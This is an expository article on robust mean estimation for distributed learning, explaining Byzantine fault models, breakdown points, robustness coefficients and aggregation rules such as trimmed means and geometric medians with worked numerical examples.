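# Robust Mean Estimation under Byzantine Faults in Distributed Learning

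## Averaging when some contributors lie

Distributed learning is the training of one machine-learning model on many machines. Each machine works through its own share of the data, and at regular intervals the machines pool their results, usually by averaging them. If a machine breaks or an attacker takes it over, it can send numbers that have nothing to do with the data, and those numbers go into the average. Robust mean estimation is the part of statistics that looks for ways to recover the average of the good entries in a list when some entries are bad and nobody knows which.

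### One round of training

A model is a list of d numbers, its parameters θ. Training adjusts them to lower a loss, which measures how badly the model does on the data. The gradient of the loss is a vector of d slopes. It points in the direction the loss rises fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers the loss.

In the simplest distributed version, n contributors hold m data samples each, and a central server holds the current parameters. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, set out round t like this:

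1. The server sends the current parameters θₜ₋₁ to every contributor.
2. Contributor i computes the gradient gᵢ of the loss on its own m samples and sends it back.
3. The server turns the n vectors into one: R = F(g₁, …, gₙ).
4. The server updates the model: θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − γR, where the learning rate γ sets the size of the step.

The function F is the aggregation rule. Ordinary training uses the plain mean, F = (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n. Robust methods change F and leave the rest of the loop mostly unchanged. In the stochastic variant, each contributor uses a random sample or a small batch in step 2 instead of all its data. This takes less computation but adds noise, so two honest contributors with identical data will still send different vectors.

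Averaging poses the same robustness problem when contributors send parameter changes instead of gradients. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 72 billion parameters that volunteers trained over the internet, with no list of approved participants. Each volunteer took 30 training steps alone, then shared a compressed version of the difference between the old parameters and the new. The update was the average of those differences.

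An equivalence result also supports studying F by itself. In *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) proved that learning among machines that do not trust each other is equivalent to a problem about averaging vectors, in the sense that a solution to either one yields a solution to the other with essentially the same guarantee. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) use that equivalence in *Byzantine Machine Learning* to justify treating much of robust learning as mean estimation.

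### What a Byzantine contributor may do

The word comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagined generals around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger. Some of them are traitors, and the traitors "may do anything they wish". (The generals were Albanian in the original title, until a colleague pointed out to Lamport that there were Albanians in the world who might object.)

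The model for distributed learning assumes that at most f of the n contributors are Byzantine and the other h = n − f are honest, meaning that they follow the instructions. A Byzantine contributor, or liar for short, may send any vector. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) also assume that liars know the whole system, including the aggregation rule and the vectors that the others propose, and can work together. The server is reliable and knows the upper limit f, but not which contributors are liars. The limit f must stay below n/2, since no method can guarantee anything once half the contributors may be lying.

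Very different mishaps fit under this definition, and they are worth keeping apart.

A crash is the mildest fault. When every message is due within the round, the server can identify a crashed machine by its missing message. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) counts any machine that fails to report as Byzantine, while Blanchard and colleagues have the server enter a zero vector for it. Crashes are common at scale. The training of Llama 3 405B, on 16,384 GPUs, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. But spare machines and restarts from the last saved copy handle most of these interruptions without a robust averaging rule.

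Bugs and faulty chips are worse when they go undetected. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) contrasts errors that halt a run with silent data corruption, where the hardware returns a wrong result and training continues. Meta attributed six interruptions in a 54-day stretch of pre-training to silent data corruption, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025). The wrong value can spread through the gradients into the parameters while the loss looks normal. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), the error that causes the largest immediate deviation is not necessarily the most harmful, because some errors fade as training continues and others bias later updates.

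A contributor can also send a misleading gradient because its data is poisoned. The machine runs the right program and computes the gradient correctly, but from bad samples. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributors whose entire dataset an adversary can rewrite from those with only some corruptible samples.

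An attacker who controls the machine itself can skip computing the gradient and send whatever vector does the most damage. Only this last case uses all the freedom allowed under the definition of a Byzantine fault.

One objection to this model is that a faulty chip is not omniscient and even a real attacker rarely sees everyone's messages, so defending against an adversary who does may be unnecessary. Farhadkhani and colleagues showed that, for a broad class of smooth losses, this stronger defence increases the error in training loss by at most a constant factor. They proved that f contributors with wholly poisoned data already force an error proportional to f/n times a measure of how much the honest contributors' gradients differ, and that a robust method keeps the error to the same order when the f contributors are fully Byzantine.

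The difference between poisoning and Byzantine attacks matters more for performance on new data. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) studied how much a trained model can change when one honest training sample changes, which limits the gap between the loss on training data and the loss on unseen data. Under poisoning, the misbehaving contributors add a term of order f/(n − f), which stays below 1 for any f under n/2. For gradient descent with one of the best-performing robust rules, and with at least a third of the contributors Byzantine, the added term is at least of order √(f/(n − 2f)), which grows without limit as f approaches n/2. A guarantee against Byzantine contributors may therefore be too pessimistic when contributors only poison their data. The Byzantine model is still useful, however, because Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and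 colleagues (2022) showed in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that an attacker can reproduce every gradient attack by poisoning data in certain personalised systems, where each user trains their own model alongside a shared one.

### One liar controls any linear rule

Now suppose the server uses a fixed weighted sum,

F = λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λₙgₙ,

with no weight equal to zero. The plain mean is the case where every weight is 1/n. Let contributor n be the only liar, and let U be any vector it would like the server to end up with. It sends

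gₙ = (U − λ₁g₁ − … − λₙ₋₁gₙ₋₁)/λₙ.

Suppose the server computes a weighted sum F = λ₁g₁ + … + λₙgₙ, where λₙ ≠ 0. If contributor n knows the other vectors, it can make F equal any vector U by sending gₙ = (U − λ₁g₁ − … − λₙ₋₁gₙ₋₁)/λₙ, because the other contributors' terms then cancel. For the plain mean, where every weight is 1/n, it sends gₙ = nU − (g₁ + … + gₙ₋₁).

The first lemma of Blanchard and colleagues, proved in two lines, shows that a single lying contributor can make a weighted average equal any vector U. This holds even with a million honest contributors. Giving a suspicious contributor a smaller weight does not help, because a liar can compensate by sending a longer vector. A weight of zero would work, but the server would have to know who is lying. If the liar chooses U to be the negative of the honest contributors' average, the model climbs the loss in every round instead of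 descending it.

The liar needs the other vectors to make the mean exactly U, but without them it can still move the mean arbitrarily far by sending a large enough vector. The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest fraction of liars that can push its output arbitrarily far away. For the plain mean, it is 1/n, the worst value possible.

Any rule that tolerates a single liar must therefore treat each vector according to what the other vectors look like. Another option is to check the work. The classical way to mask faults is to have several machines do the same computation and compare the results, but Blanchard and colleagues point out that this defeats the purpose of dividing the work. Spot checks need less computation. In the Covenant-72B run, a validator applied some of the submitted updates to the model, measured whether the loss on small batches fell, and used the scores to choose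 whose updates to average. The system also scaled updates relative to their median length so that no participant could dominate by size. This scaling blocks the crude version of the attack above, but not a vector of ordinary length that points the wrong way.

### Seven numbers

Even a one-dimensional example shows the difference between a crude lie and a careful one. Of seven contributors, five are honest and send 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which average 3, and the other two lie.

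If both liars send 100, the plain mean of all seven values is 215/7, or about 30.7, so the server takes a step roughly ten times too long. To reverse the step, they can each send −18, which makes the mean exactly −3.

In the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 100, 100, the two false values are easy to spot and delete. If both liars send 6 instead, the plain mean is 27/7, or about 3.86, compared with an honest mean of 3. This error of 0.86 is far smaller than before, but it is still nearly 30 per cent, and the liars can push the mean in the same direction every round. The server also can't tell from these numbers which values to delete, because the gap between 5 and 6 is the same as the gap between neighbouring honest values. It would receive the same seven numbers if the liars were the contributors who sent 1 and 2, in which case the honest mean would be 4.8.

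The main difficulty is that a lie that looks like honest data gets past any filter that lets the honest data through. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, warn that liars who send only moderate values are hard to detect and can still cause a significant loss of performance, even when there are few of them. The problem is worse in high dimensions, because a shift of 0.01 in one coordinate is negligible, but the same shift in each of a million coordinates gives a total shift of length 10.

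### Which average the server is after

So far "the honest contributors' average" has sounded like the obvious target. There are in fact two candidates.

The honest mean is the average of the h vectors that the honest contributors sent, 3 in the example. When those vectors are full gradients, the honest mean is the gradient of the average honest loss, so a server that had it would be training only on the honest data. Allouah and colleagues try to estimate the honest mean, which can be defined without assumptions about how the vectors were generated.

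Yin and colleagues aim to estimate the population mean, which is the expected value of the distribution from which the honest data come. In their set-up, every contributor draws its m samples independently from a single unknown distribution, and the goal is low loss on a fresh draw. The honest mean is then only an estimate of the target, with a sampling error that would exist even if nobody lied. Suppose the honest numbers are 1 to 5, with a mean of 3, and they came from a distribution whose true mean is 3.4. A rule that returns 3.4 matches the population mean exactly but is off by 0.4 from the honest mean. Yin and colleagues also point out that immunity to liars is of little use without accuracy, since a server that always outputs zero is immune but learns nothing.

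The appropriate target depends on the data. Data are homogeneous when all honest contributors draw from the same distribution. Their vectors then differ only through sampling noise, which shrinks with more samples. With a hundred times as much data behind each number, the five honest values in the example would typically be ten times closer together, at something like 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2, and a pair of 6s would stand out clearly.

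Heterogeneous data come from different distributions, as when the contributors are phones whose owners write about different things. There is then no single population to estimate, and Boudou and colleagues, for instance, define the goal as the average of the honest contributors' separate expected losses. The contributor that sent 5 may keep sending 5 however many samples it collects, because 5 accurately reflects its data, so more data no longer exposes the 6s. Allouah and colleagues note that the server can confuse a Byzantine gradient with a correct one from an honest contributor whose data are unusual. A server that errs on the side of deletion may therefore discard the only contributor with a particular kind of data.

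### No server, late messages

Some systems have no server, so every machine sends its vector to all the others and aggregates whatever it receives. A lying machine can then send 100 to one machine and 6 to another, so that honest machines compute different averages and their models drift apart. This is the Byzantine generals problem, for which Lamport and colleagues proved that when a sender fully controls the content of its messages, agreement is impossible unless more than two-thirds of the participants are honest. They showed that even approximate agreement requires the same proportion.

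Delays cause a separate problem. If a message may take arbitrarily long, a machine cannot tell whether a silent machine has failed or is only slow, and if it waits for all n messages it may wait forever. In the protocol of El-Mhamdi and colleagues, each machine moves on after at most n − f messages. Up to f of those can come from liars, which leaves as few as n − 2f honest ones. The adversary in their model, "omniscient but not omnipotent", cannot forge an honest machine's message or hold it back forever, but it can decide which ones arrive late. With the seven numbers above, a machine that stops after five messages might receive 3, 4, 5, 6 and 6, and compute a mean of 4.8 before the honest 1 and 2 arrive.

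## How the error is measured and how small it can be

Choosing between aggregation rules requires knowing how far f Byzantine workers can move each rule's output. The oldest measure of this is the breakdown point, which Hampel introduced to statistics in 1968. Donoho and Huber gave a simpler version for finite lists in 1983, which is the relevant one here because a server always receives a finite list.

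### The breakdown point and the one-half limit

*Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) restates the breakdown point as k/n, where k is the smallest number of the n honest vectors that an adversary must replace to move the output without limit. For seven numbers, k is 1 for the mean and 4 for the median. If three of the numbers are replaced, the median still lies within the range of the four honest ones, but if four are replaced with a million, the median becomes a million.

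A high breakdown point is easy to achieve with contrived rules. Oja (2005) points out in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* that a rule that always outputs the same constant has a breakdown point of 1. Davies and Gather built a more sensible example for a regression problem, which computes the ordinary estimate and then cuts it off at −n and n. The output always stays in that interval, so the breakdown point is also 1, yet the estimate still converges to the true value as data accumulate.

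Comparisons therefore make sense only among rules that share some reasonable property. The usual choice is translation equivariance, which means that if every contributor adds the same vector c to its message, the output shifts by c. This requirement excludes the constant rule but not the mean or the median.

Oja gives a short proof that half the contributors can always make a translation-equivariant rule break down. Let n be even and take any list of n vectors.

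1. Make list A by adding c to the first half of the vectors and leaving the rest alone.
2. Make list B by subtracting c from the second half and leaving the rest alone.
3. List A is list B with c added to every vector, so F(A) − F(B) = c.
4. If F(A) and F(B) both lay within a distance M of the original output, they would be at most 2M apart. But c can be as long as the adversary likes, so at least one of the two outputs moves without limit.

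Each list differs from the original in only n/2 places, so n/2 liars suffice. For odd n, the same argument works with (n + 1)/2. The exact limit is the whole-number part of (n + 1)/2, divided by n. Rousseeuw (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, traces this limit to Donoho's 1982 work and notes that some rules reach it.

Davies and Gather illustrate the limit with six numbers: 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3, and the same three with a large λ added to each. The two clusters have the same shape, so there is no way to tell from the list which one is honest. Davies and Gather also thought the result fragile, because changing 1.5 + λ to 1.51 + λ makes the shapes differ. It is then easy to devise an equivariant rule that does not break down, although the median still does. Rousseeuw was less convinced, because breakdown is a worst-case concept and one bad list is enough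 to show it. For distributed learning Rousseeuw is right, since a Byzantine worker with access to the honest vectors can copy their shape exactly.

### A bounded error can be a large one

A breakdown point near one half guarantees only a finite error. For example, a rule that adds 1,000 to the median is translation equivariant and has the same breakdown point as the median, but it is wrong by about 1,000 even when every worker is honest.

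Well-regarded rules have a milder form of the same problem. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) considers an odd number of honest contributors, split as evenly as possible between −1 and +1. With 101 of them, if 51 send −1 and 50 send +1, the mean is about −0.01 but the median is −1. The server therefore takes a step 101 times too long, even though every contributor is honest and the median has the best possible breakdown point. If one contributor switches from −1 to +1, the median jumps to +1.

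The breakdown point also does not reflect scale. An error of 1 is trivial when honest vectors are thousands apart but serious when they are within 0.01 of each other. A more useful measure would compare the error with the spread of the honest vectors.

### The robustness coefficient

Allouah and colleagues make that comparison with squared distances. For a set S of n − f contributors, write x̄(S) for the average of their vectors and V(S) for the average squared distance of those vectors from x̄(S). A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for every list of n vectors and every such set S,

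‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄(S)‖² ≤ κ · V(S).

The set S stands for the honest contributors, so V(S) is the variance of their contributions. The inequality has to hold for every S because the server cannot identify the honest set. Taking square roots shows that the error is at most √κ times the standard deviation of the honest contributions.

In the previous section's example, five honest contributors send 1 to 5, two liars send 6, and the median of all seven numbers is 4. Without knowing who lied, the honest five could be any of 21 groups. If they sent 1 to 5, their mean is 3 and their variance is 2, so the median's squared error divided by the variance is 0.5. If they sent 3, 4, 5, 6 and 6, their mean is 4.8 and their variance is 1.36, so the ratio is 0.47. The other 19 groups give smaller ratios, so the median's worst ratio on this list is 0.5. The mean of all seven numbers, 3.86, is closer to 3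 but further from 4.8, and its worst ratio is 0.65.

However, the coefficient κ must cover every possible list. If the Byzantine workers send 100 instead of 6, the plain mean's ratio rises to about 384. The ratio grows without limit as they send larger values, so no finite κ works for the plain mean.

Several things follow from the definition:

- The right-hand side contains only honest vectors when S is the honest set, so a rule with a finite κ cannot break down under f liars.
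- Multiplying every vector by ten multiplies both sides by a hundred, so κ does not depend on the units.
- If n − f contributors send exactly the same vector, their variance is zero and the rule must output that vector. This excludes the constant rule and the median plus 1,000.

The last point also implies the one-half limit without assuming translation equivariance. Suppose n = 10 and f = 5, and the server receives five 0s and five 1s. The output would have to be 0 because five contributors agree on 0, and also 1 because five agree on 1, which is impossible for any rule.

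*A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) and *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) both build on this criterion. Some papers bound the squared error and others the error itself, which matters when comparing their results. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) bounds the error itself, and its coefficient for the geometric median is the square root of the one in Allouah and colleagues.

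### The floor

When fewer than half of the contributors are faulty, a finite κ is possible, but Allouah and colleagues proved that no rule can have a κ smaller than f/(n − 2f). The proof uses a single list, in which n − f contributors send 0 and f send 1.

If the contributors who sent 0 are the honest ones, their variance is zero, so the rule must output 0. But the honest set could equally consist of the f contributors who sent 1 and n − 2f of those who sent 0. The honest mean is then f/(n − f), and since the output is 0, the squared error is f²/(n − f)². The honest variance is

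f(n − 2f)/(n − f)².

Dividing the squared error by the variance leaves f/(n − 2f), and κ must be at least that large.

With ten contributors and two liars, suppose the list is eight 0s and two 1s. The honest set might be the two 1s and six of the 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875. An estimate of 0 then has a squared error of 0.0625, a third of the variance. With four liars, suppose the list is six 0s and four 1s. The honest set might be the four 1s and two of the 0s, with a mean of 2/3 and a variance of 2/9. The same estimate then has a squared error of 4/9, twice the variance. The liars' values don't stand out in this case, because all four liars sent 0, as did two of the honest contributors.

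| Liars among ten | Smallest possible κ | Same limit in honest standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.41 |

The smallest possible κ depends only on the fraction of liars. It is 2 for ten contributors with four liars and for a thousand with 400, so adding machines lowers it only if the new machines include a smaller fraction of liars. Reducing the variance among honest contributions also reduces the error, because κ multiplies that variance.

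The floor depends partly on how error is measured, and its proof is open to the objection that it relies on the special case of zero variance. A server that receives six 0s and four 1s could output 1/3, halfway between the two candidate means of 0 and 2/3, and never be off by more than 1/3, whereas the rule that outputs 0 may be off by 2/3. But outputting 1/3 gives an infinite κ, because it is wrong when the six honest contributors all send 0. The approximation ratio divides the error by the spread of all the candidate averages, so it favours outputting 1/3.

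In practice, a server also has to guess f. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) extends the proof to a rule designed for f̂ liars when only f are present. Such a rule must output 0 when n − f̂ contributors send 0 and f̂ send 1. Because all f̂ contributors that send 1 may now be honest, the smallest possible κ rises to f̂/(n − f − f̂). If a server with ten contributors prepares for four liars but only two are present, the smallest possible κ is 1 instead of 0.33. With no liars, it is still 0.67. In that case, if six contributors send 0 and four send 1, the server outputs 0, while the plain mean would give the correct value of 0.4. Preparing for too few liars can be worse, since the natural rule for f̂ = 0 is the plain mean, which a single liar can control.

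Allouah and colleagues proved that the κ of a trimmed mean stays within a constant factor of the lower bound as long as the fraction of Byzantine contributors is below one half by a fixed margin. The κ of a median does not, because it is at least 1/3 even when one contributor in a thousand is Byzantine.

### What the earlier criteria controlled

Before 2023, papers used several other definitions of a robust rule, and guarantees under two of these definitions can mean quite different things.

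Blanchard and colleagues were concerned with direction. In their definition, (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, the honest vectors are independent random draws whose expected value is the true gradient g. The expected output E[F] must satisfy

⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)‖g‖² > 0

for some angle α below 90 degrees, where the brackets denote the inner product. This means that the output points, on average, to the same side as the gradient. A further condition limits the second, third and fourth moments of the output's length in terms of the moments of an honest vector, which keeps random variation in the steps under control. Neither condition says how close the output is to the honest mean.

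The definition is also hard to satisfy when the gradient is small. Blanchard and colleagues proved that their rule Krum, which outputs one of the received vectors, satisfies it if the noise is small enough relative to the gradient. With ten contributors, two of them Byzantine, the typical distance of an honest vector from g must be less than a sixth of the length of g. Gradients shrink towards zero as training approaches a minimum, so the condition eventually fails unless the noise shrinks as well.

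Karimireddy and colleagues measured distance instead. They assume that the expected squared distance between any two honest vectors is at most ρ², and that a fraction δ of the contributors lie. They then require the rule's expected squared error to be at most cδρ² for some constant c. They call such a rule agnostic because it may use δ but not ρ, which changes throughout training. The factor δ makes the criterion demanding, because the rule must return the honest mean exactly when there are no liars. The median of the 101 values above fails to do this. But the guarantee covers only the expected error. Their own remedy shuffles the vectors at random before aggregating them, and an unlucky shuffle can produce an error above the bound.

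Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, removed probability from the definition. A rule satisfies their criterion, (f, λ)-resilient averaging, if its distance from x̄(S) is at most λ times the largest distance between two vectors in S, again for every list and every S. The list of 0s and 1s also limits how small λ can be. The error is f/(n − f) and the largest distance between two vectors in S is 1, so λ must be at least f/(n − f), which is 0.25 for two liars in ten and 0.67 for four.

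This floor stays below 1 while f is below n/2, whereas the floor for κ grows without limit. The difference arises because the largest distance, or diameter, can far exceed the standard deviation. If 99 honest contributors send 0 and one sends 100, the diameter is 100 but the standard deviation is only about 10. One unusual honest contributor can therefore make a guarantee based on the diameter nearly worthless.

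Allouah and colleagues showed that their criterion implies the other two distance criteria. An (f, κ)-robust rule satisfies resilient averaging with λ = √(κ/2) and the agnostic criterion with c = κn/(2f). The agnostic guarantee is useful only if κ falls roughly in proportion to the fraction of Byzantine workers, f/n, as the floor does.

### The smallest coefficient that works

The definition of (f, κ)-robustness still has a gap, because a rule that satisfies it with κ = 8 also satisfies it with any larger κ. The coefficient in a paper is therefore only the smallest value proved there, and a better proof can make a rule look more robust even though the rule is unchanged. This happened with the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each coordinate separately. For ten contributors, two of them liars, and vectors of at least 32 coordinates, the formula of Farhadkhani and colleagues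 gives λ = 3.54, while the later analysis by Allouah and colleagues gives 1.89.

Bareilles and colleagues closed the gap in 2026 by defining the optimal robustness coefficient κ* of a rule as the worst ratio that can occur:

κ*(F) = sup ‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄(S)‖² / V(S),

where the supremum runs over all lists of n vectors and all sets S of n − f contributors. They leave out the case where numerator and denominator are both zero. Each rule now has exactly one coefficient for given n and f. Any single list provides a lower bound on κ*, because one can simply compute the ratio, while an upper bound needs a proof that covers every list. The value is certain only where the two bounds meet.

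By this standard, some bounds that had been called tight were loose. Allouah and colleagues called their analysis tight in the caption of their table of coefficients, but in their appendix they claimed tightness only "in order of magnitude", so the bounds could still be off by a constant factor. For Krum, they proved an upper bound of 6(n − f)/(n − 2f). Bareilles and colleagues reduced the 6 to (√2 + 1)², or about 5.83.

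The slack came from one step of the proof, where Allouah and colleagues bounded the squared length of a sum of two vectors with the inequality ‖a + b‖² ≤ 2‖a‖² + 2‖b‖². The general version of this inequality has weights 1 + t and 1 + 1/t for any positive t, which makes the constant in the Krum bound 2(1 + t) + (1 + 1/t). This constant is 6 at t = 1 and reaches its minimum of about 5.83 at t = 1/√2.

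For ten contributors and two liars, this lowers the upper bound on Krum's κ* only slightly, from 8 to about 7.8. Bareilles and colleagues also found a new lower bound, which equals 1 in this case. Their comparison table gives the universal lower bound, 0.33 here, as the earlier result, but Allouah and colleagues had already proved a separate lower bound for Krum that also equals 1. With three liars, the new bound is an improvement, raising the minimum from 0.75 to 1.33.

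Even for Krum with two Byzantine workers out of ten, the true coefficient could be anything from 1 to 7.8. Bareilles and colleagues do not determine κ* for the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean. The proven coefficients of these rules still bound the error, but a smaller proven coefficient does not by itself show that a rule is more robust.

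## Medians and trimmed means

The median resists outliers because it depends on the order of the numbers and not on their size. If the largest of seven numbers grows from 6 to 6 million, the median, which is the fourth in order, does not change. Vectors have no natural order, so there is more than one way to extend the median to them. The simplest is to take the median of each coordinate separately.

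### One coordinate at a time

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the median of the n values it received for each coordinate. If n is even, it averages the two middle values.

To compute the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, the server deletes the f largest and f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the remaining n − 2f. Yin and colleagues, who built versions of distributed gradient descent on the median and the trimmed mean, made the fraction deleted from each end a parameter. Deleting nothing gives the plain mean, and deleting as much as possible gives the median.

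Sorting takes about n log n steps per coordinate, or dn log n in total. A selection algorithm can find the median or the two cut-off values without a full sort, which reduces the total to order nd, the same as for the plain mean.

Trimming works because every value that survives it lies within the range of the honest values. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Online Resource Allocation* (2025), in which networked machines trim the values they receive from their neighbours, gives a short proof. Any value larger than every honest one must come from a Byzantine machine, so there are at most f such values, and trimming the f largest values removes them all. The same argument works at the lower end.

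A trimmed mean is robust only if it deletes at least f values from each end, where f is the number of Byzantine clients. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* proves that a trimmed mean that deletes fewer has no finite robustness coefficient κ. For example, suppose five honest clients send 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and two Byzantine clients both send 100. If the server deletes only one value from each end, it averages 2, 3, 4, 5 and 100 and gets 22.8. The server can compute the median without estimating f.

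### The point with the smallest total distance

The geometric median treats each vector as a whole. It is the point y that minimises the sum of the distances to the received vectors,

‖y − x₁‖ + … + ‖y − xₙ‖.

Minsker and Strawn (2023), in *The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation*, trace the geometric median back to Fermat and Torricelli. In one dimension, it is the ordinary median. The geometric median is unique unless all the vectors lie on one straight line.

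Minimising the sum of squared distances instead would give the plain mean. Each vector would then pull on the estimate in proportion to its distance, so a Byzantine worker could pull arbitrarily hard by sending a vector far enough away. With plain distances, every vector pulls with strength 1 however far away it is, so the Byzantine workers' combined pull is at most f. If the estimate drifted far from the honest vectors, at least n − f pulls would point back in nearly the same direction and outweigh the Byzantine ones.

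No general formula gives the geometric median, so the server has to approximate it. The usual method is Weiszfeld's algorithm, from 1937:

1. Start from a guess z, such as the plain mean.
2. Give each vector xᵢ the weight 1/‖z − xᵢ‖.
3. Replace z with the weighted average of the vectors.
4. Repeat until z hardly moves.

On the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 100, 100, the plain mean is 30.7. The next three estimates are 16.4, 8.9 and 5.7, and later estimates continue to fall towards the median, 4. The two false values of 100 lose influence at each step because the estimate moves away from them.

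Each step takes on the order of nd operations. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) cites a result that, under some assumptions, the number of steps is of order one over the error tolerance, and adds that convergence is fast in almost all practical cases. If an estimate equals one of the vectors, step 2 divides by zero and the algorithm can fail. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) uses a smoothed version that avoids this.

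It is less obvious when to stop. Most convergence results bound how far the total distance is above its minimum, but the server needs to know how far z is from the geometric median itself. Minsker and Strawn derived a test for this that works with any algorithm, provided the vectors don't all lie on a line. The server averages the n unit vectors pointing from z to the contributed vectors. If the length of that average is below a threshold computed from the contributed vectors, z is within the desired distance. Stopping early adds more error when there are many Byzantine contributors. In the guarantee used by Pillutla and colleagues, the term for the approximation error is divided by 1 − 2f/n when all contributors have equal weight, so it is five times as large when 40 per cent are Byzantine as when none are.

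The geometric median also suits systems with secure averaging, a cryptographic protocol that reveals an average to the server but no individual vector. Weiszfeld's algorithm approximates the median using only weighted averages, and Pillutla and colleagues' version used three times as much communication as plain averaging. However, devices must follow the protocol during the averaging. Pillutla and colleagues allow a device to submit any vector, but they exclude fully Byzantine devices, which could also misbehave while the weights are being computed.

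### The same answer to both lies

In the seven-number example, the honest contributors send 1 to 5, with a mean of 3. If both liars send 100, the median and the geometric median are both 4. The trimmed mean drops 1, 2, 100 and 100 and averages 3, 4 and 5, which also gives 4. All three results are the same if both liars send 6 instead, because the fourth number is still 4 and trimming still leaves 3, 4 and 5.

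All three rules are therefore off by 1 under either lie, which is the most error that two liars can cause here. The plain mean is off by 27.7 under the crude lie but only 0.86 under the subtle one. Its error has no upper limit, but when both liars send the same number x, the error is 2/7 of the distance between x and 3. So the plain mean is closer to the honest mean than the robust rules are for any shared lie between −0.5 and 6.5, except 3, where every rule is exact.

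The robust rules do worse in that range because they discard honest values. When the Byzantine workers send 6, the trimmed mean removes the two 6s and an equal number of values from the low end, the honest 1 and 2, so it averages only the upper part of the honest list.

### How the coefficients compare

Allouah and colleagues list a robustness coefficient κ for each rule in their main text, but they omit numerical constants there. The full versions, from their appendix, are

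- trimmed mean: κ = 6f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f));
- geometric median and coordinate-wise median: κ = 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))².

*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) repeats the trimmed-mean formula with the fraction of liars in place of f and n. For ten contributors, the formulas give these values:

| Liars among ten | Smallest possible κ | Trimmed mean | Either median |
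|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.84 | 5.06 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 7.11 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.88 | 12.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 36 | 36 |

When one contributor in a thousand is Byzantine, the trimmed mean's coefficient falls to about 0.006, while the medians' coefficient stays just above 4. The trimmed mean has the smaller coefficient whenever fewer than 40 per cent of the contributors are Byzantine.

The proofs show where the difference comes from. The values that survive trimming include at most f Byzantine values and lack at most 2f honest ones, so they differ from the full set of honest values in at most 3f places. Trimming also deletes honest values on both sides of each surviving Byzantine value, and at least one of these is at least as far from the honest mean as the Byzantine value is. The trimmed mean's error therefore comes from at most 3f values, none more extreme than the honest data, and it vanishes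 as f goes to zero. *Byzantine-Robust Sparse Regression with Missing Covariates* (2026) uses the same count to show that the error in each coordinate is at most 3f/(n − 2f) times the largest honest deviation from the honest mean.

For the geometric median, let D be its distance from the honest mean. Moving from the honest mean to the geometric median brings each liar's vector closer by at most D, which saves at most fD in total distance. It takes the estimate further from each honest vector by at least D minus twice that vector's distance from the honest mean. The total cannot rise, because the geometric median minimises it, and rearranging gives

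D ≤ 2/(n − 2f) · (sum of the honest vectors' distances from their mean).

This sum covers every honest vector, so the bound does not vanish when f is zero. It then guarantees only that the geometric median's distance from the mean is at most twice the average distance of the honest vectors from the mean.

In one dimension, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median are the same, so the same κ holds for the coordinate-wise median in each coordinate. This κ also holds for whole vectors, because squared errors and variances both add up across coordinates.

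### When the honest values are lopsided

A better proof could lower the constant 4, but it could not make the medians' κ shrink with f/n, because the median can be far from the mean even when everyone is honest, as in the earlier list of 51 −1s and 50 +1s.

Suppose that one of 1,000 contributors is a liar, and that one coordinate of the gradient concerns a word that about 40 per cent of them use. Of the honest contributors, 600 send 0 and 399 send 1, so the honest mean is 0.399. The liar sends 0. The median is 0 with or without the liar, so it misses the contribution of everyone who uses the word. Its squared error is two-thirds of the honest variance. The trimmed mean deletes one 0 and one 1 and averages the other 998 values, which gives 0.399, within 0.001 of the honest mean.

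Allouah and colleagues derived their lower bound of 1/3 from an example in which the honest contributors are split evenly between −1 and +1, with any extra one at +1. All the Byzantine contributors also send +1, so both medians are +1. The 1/3 bound holds even for very small groups. With one Byzantine contributor in a thousand, the same example gives 0.998.

With more liars, the medians can even differ from the value that most honest contributors sent. Suppose three of ten contributors are liars, and four of the honest ones send 1 while the other three send 0. If the liars send 0, both medians are 0, while the honest mean is 4/7, so the squared error is 1.33 times the variance of the honest values. Bareilles and colleagues used this list to derive a lower bound on the κ of Krum, which also outputs 0 on it, so the same bound applies to the medians.

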